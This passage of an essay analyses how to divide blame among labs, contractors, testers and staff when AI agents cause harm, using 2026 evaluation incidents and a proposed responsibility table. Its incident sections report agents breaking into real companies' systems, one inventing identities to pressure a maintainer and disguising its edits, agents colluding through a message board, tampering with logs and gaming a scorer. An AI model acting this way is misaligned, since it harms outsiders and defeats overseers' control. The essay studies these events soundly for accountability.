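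He distrusted the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. A lab that knowingly sold a dishonest model is still to blame, even if its competitors did so too. The excuse is tempting for labs because a swap test could show that a rival's model would have lied to the shopkeeper just as often, which would make the lab's measured contribution zero.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in 1996 and added three other barriers to accountability, all of which are familiar from agent experiments. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, much as labs now treat facts invented by their models. People blame the computer, as a company does when it says that its agent acted on its own. Software companies claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming responsibility for what they own, as scaffold builders do when they license a scaffold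 "as is". These barriers make blame harder to assign but don't make anyone less blameworthy, and the parties have built some of them deliberately.

The experts' ratings carry a similar danger. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, none of them may accept it, which they call an "accountability sink". They would keep the primary responsibility with developers and governments and treat everyone else as an extra layer of defence.

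Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes no one can justly be blamed for what a machine does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that with an ordinary machine, we hold the operator responsible if it works as specified and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Matthias thought this approach fails for machines that learn, because their makers and operators can't predict or fully control what they will do, and it is unjust to blame people for what they couldn't predict or control. He called the result a "responsibility gap".

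His critics attack different steps of his argument. Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is such a gap. He argued that holding people responsible includes asking them to explain themselves and do better, which is still possible when a machine surprises them. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when these gaps are supposed to arise, and why they would matter if they did. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there is a problem but divide it into several gaps. Missing blame is one, and another is that the public may be unable to get an explanation even when somebody is plainly at fault.

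Matthias's argument is weaker than it seems for most agent experiments. The experimenter can't predict the particular email, but it knows the agent is unpredictable, and it controls the decision to let the agent write to strangers. A responsibility gap exists only if everyone also took reasonable care. Suppose the approval setting had worked, and a student had read the email about the reusable cups and phoned both neighbouring shops to check it. If a confused assistant at each shop had confirmed the false figures, the shopkeeper would still have lost £400, but nobody would deserve blame. The university group would still owe him a correction and an explanation. A party that claims to be in such a case should have to show what care it took.

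### Crumple zones and complicity

People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame despite having little control, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

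Adding a human reviewer to an agent experiment can create a crumple zone. If an agent writes 480 emails during an eight-hour shift, its reviewer has one minute for each, with no time to phone a shop. Happe and colleagues also warn that people who rely heavily on AI tend to go along with its judgment and may approve destructive actions despite the formal oversight. If a false email gets through, the log will show that the reviewer approved it, but most of the blame belongs to whoever set the workload. This differs from the case of the research assistant who noticed that approvals had stopped and carried on anyway, because the assistant knew of the problem and could have raised the alarm.

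The opposite mistake is to excuse everybody whose own contribution was small. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that a single crew member's absence would have made almost no difference to the destruction. Kutz argued that every crew member was still accountable, because each intentionally took part in what they did together.

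Kutz's principle helps distinguish partners from suppliers. Anthropic and Andon Labs planned Project Vend together, so either could be complicit in a shared decision that the other carried out. A lab that sells access to thousands of customers hasn't joined each customer's project in that sense, so any blame it bears must rest on its own carelessness.

The principle has a limit, because people are complicit only in what they intend to take part in. Nobody on the university's team joined a plan to deceive a shopkeeper. If the team had agreed to let an agent email strangers without review, every member who helped would share the blame for that decision, including a junior researcher whose objection would have changed nothing. But they wouldn't all be equally to blame for the lie, because some may have had much better reason than others to expect it.

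### Whether blame is a fixed sum

OpenAI answered California's lawsuit by saying that every major lab had found the same problem, which invited the public to divide the blame among them. Such arguments assume that each harm carries a fixed amount of blame, so that blaming one party more means blaming another less. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this assumption the "pie fallacy".

Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, because it depends on each party's own choices and knowledge. If two people independently poison the same drink, neither can claim only half the blame for the death. If everyone took proper care, there may be no blame to divide. It is easy to assume that blame has a fixed total because damages and Shapley shares do. For example, if the lab pays $30,000 of the baker's $100,000 in damages, the others have only $70,000 left to pay.

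Happe and colleagues describe the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that when many individually neutral actions combine to cause a morally significant harm, every party that causally contributed is by default *fully* responsible, whatever it intended, though a party can rebut this presumption. The presumption is useful for making every party explain itself, but it would be unfair as a final judgment. Floridi's title, *Faultless Responsibility*, acknowledges that such responsibility needn't involve fault, so it is closer to answerability than to blame.

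The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary people treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues can't answer this because its jurors had to assign shares that added up to exactly 100%. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants could blame one party more without blaming another less. The user's average blame still fell from 50 to 28 when the AI consisted of two components instead of one, though the user had done exactly the same thing, while the total rose from about 124 to 177. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the later one was older on average. People seem to blame one party less when others are added, but they don't treat total blame as fixed.

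One party's wrongdoing can justly reduce another's blame, but only if it gives the other party an excuse. Suppose the baker's lawyers discover that the lab concealed tests in which its model attacked computers outside the permitted network. If the start-up would have supervised the agent overnight had it known about those tests, the concealment partly excuses the start-up. If the lawyers instead discover that the lab copied its training data illegally, the lab looks worse, but the start-up was just as careless. When one party tries to shift blame to another, an investigator can ask what the second party's wrongdoing prevented the first from knowing or doing.

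### Holding the AI itself accountable

The most practical argument for making an AI accountable starts with agents that have no owner. Leibo and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms somebody, there may be no person to sue. They argue that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor wouldn't help, because sponsors can die or hide behind shell companies.

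Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's money or halt its software. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and, if the owner doesn't appear to defend the claim, sell it to pay the injured party. The rule exists because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that a ship is conscious. Legislatures could make an agent accountable in this way without giving it a vote or any other human right. They could also require the agent to hold a fund or insurance against the damage it might do.

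This is a serious answer to the question of who pays, but it isn't an argument for blaming the AI. A court can arrest a ship without judging that the ship behaved badly. The proposal could also leave outsiders with less compensation. The idea of a fund comes from Roman law, which let slave owners give a slave a sum to trade with and limited the owner's liability to that amount. If a start-up's agent held $5,000 and the start-up's liability stopped there, the baker would be $95,000 short. The fund would cap her compensation without her agreement. It would be safer for the fund to supplement the experimenter's liability.

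Burgess expects society to treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as something like children, and only later as responsible individuals. He thinks that tracing an agent's behaviour to particular people will sometimes become impractical because so many authors and suppliers have shaped it, and that looking for a human scapegoat is too simple. He may be right about the distant future, but an experiment normally has an experimenter who can be found, and difficulty in tracing human choices is a reason to keep better records.

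For blame to have a point, its target should be able to understand the criticism and act differently because of it. An agent can apologize convincingly, as Ash did, and then carry on as before. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it kept replying whenever somebody new addressed it. People should retrain, restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but these repairs don't settle who should have made them earlier. *Agents of Chaos* sensibly uses "responsibility" only for people and institutions, even while it describes what its agents "believed" and "refused".

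### Questions for weighing each party's blame

An investigator can put the same questions to every organisation and, where possible, to each person within it.

1. What did this party decide or fail to do, and what else could it have done at the time?
2. What did it know on that date, and what would a cheap test have told it?
3. Was this category of harm foreseeable, described narrowly enough to suggest a precaution?
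4. What had it promised or taken on, and who was relying on it?
5. Did it tell the others about dangers that only it could see?
6. If it relied on somebody else, did it have good reason to, and could it easily have checked?
7. Did the person whose name is in the log have the time, information and authority to prevent the harm?
8. If it blames another party, how did that party's conduct stop it from knowing or doing better?

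The answers can support a ranking, but not percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors similar yes-or-no questions, based on a psychological theory of blame, about whether each party caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more yes answers received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. But parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

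For the baker's burn, the answers might look like this.

| | Start-up | Software company | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could have done | Test the filter; watch the agent overnight | Test the filter before selling it | Train the model to stay within its instructions; warn customers |
| What it knew or should have known | That a hacking agent might attack the wrong computer | That customers would use the filter to contain such agents | Depends on its test results |
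| Its best excuse | It had bought a filter for this purpose | The bug was hard to find | It didn't know about the run |
| How good the excuse is | Weak, because a check took minutes | Weak if ordinary testing would have found the bug | Good for the lack of supervision, irrelevant to the model's known faults |

On these facts, the start-up deserves the most blame. It alone decided to run a hacking agent unattended, and it skipped an easy check. The software company comes next, because the filter's only purpose was to contain the agent. The lab comes last if it tested its model properly and found nothing. If it had seen the model attack forbidden targets and kept quiet, it would deserve the most blame, though the start-up would still be to blame for leaving the agent unattended all night.

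## Evaluations in 2026 that reached real people and systems

In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to attack simulated computers broke into real companies' systems, and one tried to deceive a real programmer. Who controlled what differed from case to case. A contractor ran tests for Meta, Google and Anthropic, a British government body tested two labs' models, and OpenAI did everything itself. The organisations have also said a good deal publicly about who was at fault, so an investigator can compare their statements with the evidence.

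### One contractor and four labs

The security company Irregular tests labs' models before release. In a typical exercise, called "capture the flag", the tester hides a secret on one computer in a simulated network and tells the agent to break in and find it. The labs switch off their usual safeguards for these tests to find out what the model could do without them. The network therefore has to be sealed, but Irregular ran some of its tests on networks that weren't.

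Anthropic made the first disclosure on 30 July, reporting that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI followed on 4 August and Meta a day later. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company that Meta did not name. According to a source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Google later confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies in May, also during an Irregular test. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2026), Gemini used passwords it had guessed or login details it had found in public.

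The News reported that Meta blamed its contractor, Irregular, saying a misconfiguration by the firm had inadvertently given the model internet access. Meta said it was investigating.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* largely accepts this. Irregular writes that it unintentionally left internet access on, and that its engineers had picked a fictional company name that matched a real domain through "human oversight". The agents' instructions included the name and the internal addresses where they would find the simulated company. In a handful of runs, the agents attacked the real domain instead, though nobody had told them to. Models from different labs made the same mistake in the same environment, which is a rough version of a swap test and suggests that the environment mattered a great deal.

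Irregular also maintains that every disclosure since 30 July concerns the same underlying issue, which began in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes incidents in three different scenarios that had only the open connection in common. The matching name explains only one of them. In another, the agent published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. In the third, it couldn't reach its simulated target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company.

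The difference affects how much blame Irregular deserves. A careful company could easily overlook an obscure domain name, and Irregular says it had run a background check. Leaving the connection open is a worse mistake. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt describes blocking internet access as a matter of "basic control measures".

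Neither company has explained how the connection came to be open. Anthropic attributes it to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Irregular, which considers controlled internet access critical to some realistic tests, may have allowed some access on purpose while Anthropic assumed there was none. If so, both failed to agree the set-up properly. Alternatively, Irregular may have tried to block access and failed, which would make the mistake mostly its own. Its promise of a clearer process for agreeing each set-up with customers fits the first explanation, while the word "unintentionally" fits the second. The test's written specification and the history of its network settings would probably show which is correct. A critic quoted by The Record complains that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because Irregular gives no dates and names nobody responsible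 for the repairs.

An investigator should also ask who set the deadlines. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. If the labs' release schedules left no time to check the network, the labs share the blame for the missing check.

Irregular has a fair excuse for not noticing the attacks sooner. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run, and the logs of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity. But their rarity is a weak reason for having no safeguard, because rare attacks become likely over many runs. If each run had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, the chance of at least one attack in 10,000 runs would be about 63%. Anthropic alone reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, though Irregular did not host all of them.

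### The fault that Anthropic accepted

The machines with the open connection belonged to Irregular's test environment, but Anthropic supplied a prompt that said Claude had no internet access. Nobody had checked whether this was true. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret, so when Claude found a real company's website, it had some reason to treat the site as part of the exercise.

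In its July post, Anthropic listed checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing the connections beforehand, watching the logs during the runs and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It wrote that both companies could have done more. It judged the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a model failure. It also promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but the words "as if" mean that it did not accept sole responsibility.

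A month later, Anthropic accepted more responsibility in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits its task. The other is a willingness to do harm for a narrow goal. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had begun a company-wide effort to improve security in April, but that effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

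Anthropic acknowledged in a parenthesis that it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. This admission matters most for blame because it shows Anthropic knew that its models might behave like this, even if it could not have predicted the malicious package. The system cards are public, so Irregular, which tests these models professionally, could have known too.

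Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, contributed to the faults. Its automated monitors had flagged some of these tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings. To test the idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outsiders' systems, while the company's released models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that such training can cause this kind of misconduct, but not that it did so in these incidents, and Anthropic presents that link only as a hypothesis.

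In the August post, Anthropic also states that its internal security "was not a contributing factor". This is true in the sense that the agents never had to get past the defences around Anthropic's own systems. But it doesn't excuse how Anthropic supervised its evaluations, and the company criticises that supervision in the same post.

The transcripts support the view that the models contributed to the misconduct. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was probably real but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. An unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Irregular therefore goes too far in suggesting that the incident reveals nothing notable about any specific model's behaviour. However, Anthropic rightly warns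 that this was not a controlled comparison, since the models faced different scenarios.

### Whether a contractor's error excuses the lab

Labs hire outside testers partly because the testers know more about building realistic attacks. Labs also want an independent opinion, which would be worth less if they controlled every detail of the test. A lab that chose an established specialist and was assured that the network was sealed has a reasonable excuse for believing it.

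But the assurance seems to have been easy to check. Somebody could have told an agent on the test network to open an outside web page. The start-up in the baker's case skipped the same check.

Anthropic could also have found the problem afterwards by reviewing its transcripts sooner. The earliest incidents date from April, but the review began on 23 July. Anthropic found signs of internet access that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. It had learned what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure two days before the review began, which partly excuses the delay. Still, a review this short would have been feasible in May.

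The lab also created much of the danger that the contractor had to contain, by supplying a model with strong hacking abilities and letting the contractor run it without the usual safeguards. American law has a comparable rule, under which someone who hires a contractor for inherently dangerous work can be liable for the contractor's carelessness. Morally, too, a lab is less justified in simply trusting a contractor when the model it hands over is more dangerous.

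Meta's statement is therefore accurate, but it explains only why the connection was open, not what Meta had done to make sure it was closed. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised this point in a letter to Meta, questioning the company's own containment and monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Until Meta answers, an investigator can conclude that Irregular made the error, but not that Meta took reasonable care.

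The lab would be almost completely excused if Irregular, its contractor, had shown that the network was sealed and then opened it without telling anyone. The lab would then be like the university group whose approval setting the software company disabled. No public account describes anything like that.

None of this reduces Irregular's blame. Four labs relied on the company for the same thing, and it could have provided that more easily than anyone else. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

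### AISI's live-internet runs

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. It had switched on internet access deliberately, so a misconfigured connection was not to blame, and it had disabled the labs' safety filters (classifiers). In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

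In the worst of these cases, a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created several false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's *Incident Report* states that the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

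Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts depend on how often each model ran. If Mythos 5 had made 102 of the runs and Sol 12, both models would have averaged one unsanctioned action every six runs.

AISI reports the number of runs, so readers can calculate the rates. Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions.

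| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 |
| Actions per run | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) |

The share of runs is the better measure for comparing the models, because one persistent agent can produce many actions while pursuing a single plan. AISI says this is roughly what happened. By that measure, Mythos 5 misbehaved about seven times as often as Sol. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time.

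The runs weren't independent, though. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents followed them. OpenAI reports that Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, so even Sol's bad run may have depended partly on Mythos 5. AISI also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task. The comparison would be unfair if one model received more of those faulty instructions. The result still agrees with AISI's later simulated comparison, so Mythos 5 probably contributed more than Sol would have in its place.

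AISI nonetheless deserves the most blame, because it chose the task, opened the internet connection and supervised the runs. It told the agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. Its general security monitoring detected the activity on the fourth day, and it had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. AISI concedes that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

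AISI also writes that, given the labs' training, it had not been clear that agents needed explicit instructions about the internet. This explanation is less convincing. An ordinary customer could reasonably rely on that training, but AISI's job is to find out whether a model is safe, so it should not have designed the test on the assumption that it was. AISI now says much the same, recommending containment that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour.

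### Agreeing to switch off the safeguards

The labs had allowed AISI, as a trusted tester, to disable their classifiers. This permission was not wrong in itself, because a test with the classifiers on mainly measures how well they work, and a lab that allowed only such tests could use them to hide a dangerous model.

However, the filters protect outsiders as well as customers. A lab that agrees to remove them knows it is removing a protection, so it should find out what will replace them. Anthropic accepts this principle in its July post, writing that running a model without these safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

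In Irregular's tests, the sealed network was meant to be the replacement, but the labs wrongly assumed that it existed. In its own tests, AISI deliberately left the connection open. Public statements by Anthropic and OpenAI don't make clear whether they knew this. If they did, they agreed to a test in which little except the model's own training protected the public from the agent. If they didn't, they could have asked, and the possibility should have occurred to them because AISI describes both of its choices as common practice in the field. OpenAI has promised to review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, which suggests that labs can influence these decisions.

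Either way, the labs share some of the blame, and how much depends on what the missing filter would have stopped. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in Irregular's environment. It's less clear that a hacking filter would have stopped an agent from inventing people to argue with a maintainer. Allowing the filter's removal contributed little to any misconduct it would have missed, and the lab's responsibility for that misconduct depends on how it trained the model.

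The main objection to blaming labs for giving permission is that they will refuse it, so governments will learn less about dangerous models. A lab could also use safety conditions as a pretext for controlling an independent test. These risks are real, but a lab can ask how a tester will contain an agent without interfering with what the test measures. If the lab receives a credible answer and checks what it can, most of the blame for a later failure belongs to the tester.

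### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI trained the models that broke into Hugging Face. It also built their test environment and chose and ran the tasks, so an investigator has to divide the blame among OpenAI's own teams and managers.

In May, well before the break-in, agents in training began leaving one another messages in a service that OpenAI hosted for downloading software. By 26 May, some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to the same improvised message board, and they advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline and made repairs.

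LASST's lawsuit alleges that evaluations resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July.

| Decision | Who made it | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model for persistence, with some tasks that rewarded exploiting the environment | Training staff; nobody named | That models often look for ways to cheat; the rising rate came to light in a later review |
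| Run the evaluation without the monitoring used on most internal coding agents | Nobody named | That these were hacking tests with reduced safeguards |
| Take no effective action in late May | An internal team and whoever it told | That an agent was using the message board and had reached the internet |
| Let the evaluation continue on 27 June | On-call staff | That agents were exchanging messages and probing the network |
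| Resume evaluations on 7 July | Nobody named | That agents had taken over the software service |

The restart is the hardest decision to defend. The agents next got out through a different flaw, which nobody could have predicted and which was unknown even to JFrog, the company that makes the software. But OpenAI had just seen agents in the same kind of test take over the same service, so it could foresee that they might do it again. It could have kept the evaluation off or had somebody watch it closely.

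OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This may excuse them personally, but not the company, because its on-call staff had traced activity to that board eight days earlier. The failure was in how the company passed information to the people who needed it.

The on-call staff had the facts and let the run continue, but putting most of the blame on them could make them a moral crumple zone. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If the old rules left this unclear, much of the blame shifts to the managers responsible for those rules. An investigator would need the rules in force on 27 June and the staff's messages from that day.

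OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. News outlets quoted this wording, including Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI admitted fault only in the blog post it published the same day, where it wrote that the signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. Both sentences mention the benefit of hindsight, but hindsight was hardly needed, because OpenAI's own staff saw the signals at the time.

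Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Whoever gave agents apparently impossible tasks, with no easy way to give up, therefore probably contributed a lot to the incident. OpenAI also reran the evaluation with the scaffold and system prompt of ordinary ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects, but it suggests that the same model was far less dangerous in a different set-up.

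A third finding is OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, knowing what the agents had done, so the fair comparison is with the monitors it had in early July. Those might have worked too, since OpenAI was already using them widely elsewhere, but this result doesn't measure how well they would have done.

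Outsiders have checked only part of the story. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs.

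This supports OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. It provides much less evidence about why people failed to stop them, because the investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Four of the five decisions in the table came or began before 7 July, and the fifth dates from that day. The main evidence of what the staff knew in May and June is still OpenAI's own report, which doesn't name any of them.

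### Public blame and the evidence

| Test | Model | Set-up | Goal | Public statements of fault | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta | Irregular | Irregular's scenario; author of the prompt unclear | Meta blamed Irregular; Irregular accepted an unintentional error | Irregular left the connection open; whether Meta took reasonable care is unknown |
| Google | Google | Irregular | Probably Irregular's scenario | Google confirmed the breaches | Too little to divide the blame |
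| Anthropic | Anthropic | Irregular | Irregular's scenarios; Anthropic's prompt | Anthropic cited a misunderstanding, then accepted faults in its supervision and its models | Both are to blame, and only their records could say who caused the misunderstanding |
| AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | AISI | AISI accepted that its design contributed; OpenAI pointed to the testing conditions and more capable models; Anthropic accepted faults in its model | AISI most; Anthropic for Mythos 5's conduct; both labs if they didn't ask about containment |
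| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI, with JFrog's software | OpenAI | OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" | OpenAI; how to divide the blame among its staff is unresolved |

The organisations that had the most to explain about their own conduct generally published the most, which gives critics more to quote and makes those organisations easier to blame. Meta's short statement exposes it to less criticism than Anthropic's two long posts, though both companies relied on the same contractor. An investigator should record any point Meta doesn't address as a gap to fill, and should not count Anthropic's admissions as evidence that it was more careless than Meta.

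### Answering to the organisations that were attacked

The affected organisations could be told before anyone settled who was to blame. Anthropic identified its three incidents on Friday 24 July and contacted the organisations the following Monday. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. By then, at least one organisation's break-in was about three months old.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found login details belonging to Hugging Face among files its agents had stored, and told Hugging Face that its agents might have been responsible. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project its agent had attacked, before publishing its report. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had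 contacted.

Several labs' models attacked the same site, whose domain matched that of Irregular's fictional company. Each lab could describe only its own model's runs. Only Irregular could see them all, so it owed the site's owner a full account of what the agents had taken and when. Irregular has acknowledged that the site lacked several common security measures, which may explain why the agents got in so easily, but the owner had not agreed to take part in a test.

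## Settling responsibilities before an experiment

One written line naming the person who had to test the internet connection would probably have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular before any agent ran.

The parties to an experiment can write such a line for every important duty. The experimenter should write the list, because it decides whether the agent will deal with strangers and can refuse to start while a line is blank. Each line needs a person's name, since "the contractor" doesn't tell the others whom to call on a weekend. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The person named also needs the power to perform the duty and a way to show the others that it has worked.

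### Existing ways of sharing duties

Cloud-computing companies already publish tables that divide responsibilities between themselves and their customers. Under Microsoft's original scheme, a customer with its own servers is responsible for everything, and hands over some duties when it rents Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* extends this to AI in three layers: the platform that hosts the model, the application that connects it to data and plugins, and the way people use the application. Microsoft takes operational responsibility for all of a finished product such as Copilot, including plugins and safety systems. When customers build their own applications on Azure AI, they share responsibility with Microsoft for designing, tuning and integrating the model.

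An experimenter can borrow the principle that whoever runs part of a system is responsible for that part. But calling a duty "shared" is too vague for an agent with a mailbox, because two companies can share a duty without either performing it.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, also uses the phrase "shared responsibility" in its 2026 terms. According to its *Updates to Legal Terms*, the customer controls the AI's settings, authorises its actions and is responsible for them, including any charges from a connected agent. Vercel supplies the settings and activity logs. This division is clear, and it is fair when the customer gave an outside agent too much access, but less fair when Vercel's own AI makes a mistake within sensible limits, since the customer can't retrain it. Vercel warns that AI can make mistakes and that customers should evaluate its outputs before relying on them,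 but this is difficult when the output is an action the AI has already taken.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a more detailed proposal by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, divides duties among the model developer, the "system deployer" that builds and operates the system around the model, and the user. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have kept control of purchases, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. The paper proposes making at least one person or organisation accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it.

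The paper left open how to divide a duty between two organisations in the same role, which is the usual difficulty when a lab and a contractor test a model together. It also left open how an outsider can tell a user that an agent is causing harm.

### Ten matters to assign

1. Choice and version of the model. The experimenter should choose the model, because it knows the task, but only the lab can keep the version fixed.
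2. Prompt and goal. The experimenter should approve both, even if a contractor drafts them, because they determine what the agent will ask of strangers.
3. Permissions. The experimenter should set the limits and the scaffold builder should enforce them in code, since a model may ignore a written instruction. Some actions need a check outside the agent's control. ITPro's example is a change to a supplier's bank details.
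4. Isolation of the test environment. This belongs to whoever runs the machines, usually the contractor, but another party should test it. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent can get round a technical block by emailing a person and persuading them to do the forbidden thing, so the limits must cover people as well as websites.
5. Monitoring. The experimenter's staff are best placed, because they know what a normal day looks like. A lab might notice hacking but would rarely know that an email had misled a supplier. A second model can read everything, although text that hijacks the first model may hijack the second too.
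6. Authority to halt. Whoever monitors the agent should be able to stop it without asking permission, with the scaffold builder as a backup. Stopping can leave business unfinished, as when an agent has sent two of five invitations to a meeting, so that person also needs a list of open dealings.
7. Contact for outsiders. This should be the experimenter, which chose to involve them.
8. Logs. The scaffold builder's software sees every prompt and tool call, so it should keep the logs. The experimenter should get a daily copy, or the contractor will hold the only evidence about its own work.
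9. Notification of incidents. Whoever discovers an incident should tell the other parties at once, and the experimenter should tell the outsider. The lab should warn its other customers, because only it knows who they are.
10. Payment of claims. The experimenter should pay valid claims first and recover the money from the others later, so that the outsider doesn't have to wait while three organisations argue.

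If a matter needs two people, it should have two lines.

### A responsibility table for a small shop

Suppose a university research group wants an agent to run a snack and stationery shop in a student building for six weeks. A lab supplies the model and a contractor supplies the scaffold. Keller leads the group and Price supervises the shop for her. Holt is the contractor's engineer, and Moreau works for the lab.

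| Duty | Who | What that person does | Proof before opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Keller | Chooses after reading the lab's test results | Signed note of her reasons |
| Version of model | Moreau | Keeps it fixed for six weeks | Version number in every log entry |
| Prompt and goal | Keller | Approves every change; requires first messages to disclose that the sender is an AI | Dated copy |
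| Permissions | Holt | Enforces Keller's limits: £300 an order, 12 suppliers, approval of each first message | Ten attempts to exceed the limits all fail |
| Isolation | Holt | Blocks everything except email, the till and the supplier account | Price has the agent try to open an outside web page |
| Monitoring | Price | Reads all messages at 10, 12, 2 and 4 | The agent stops if Price misses a check |
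| Authority to halt | Price; Holt if Price is away | Stops the agent and gets a list of open dealings | Timed drill, under five minutes |
| Contact for outsiders | Price | Answers the phone number printed in every email | Test call from a stranger's phone |
| Logs | Holt | Keeps them for two years; sends Keller a daily copy | Keller reconstructs a test order from her copy |
| Notification | Keller | Makes sure the outsider hears the same day, and the lab and contractor within 24 hours | Contact list that works at weekends |
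| Payment of claims | Keller | Pays valid claims within 14 days | £5,000 in reserve |

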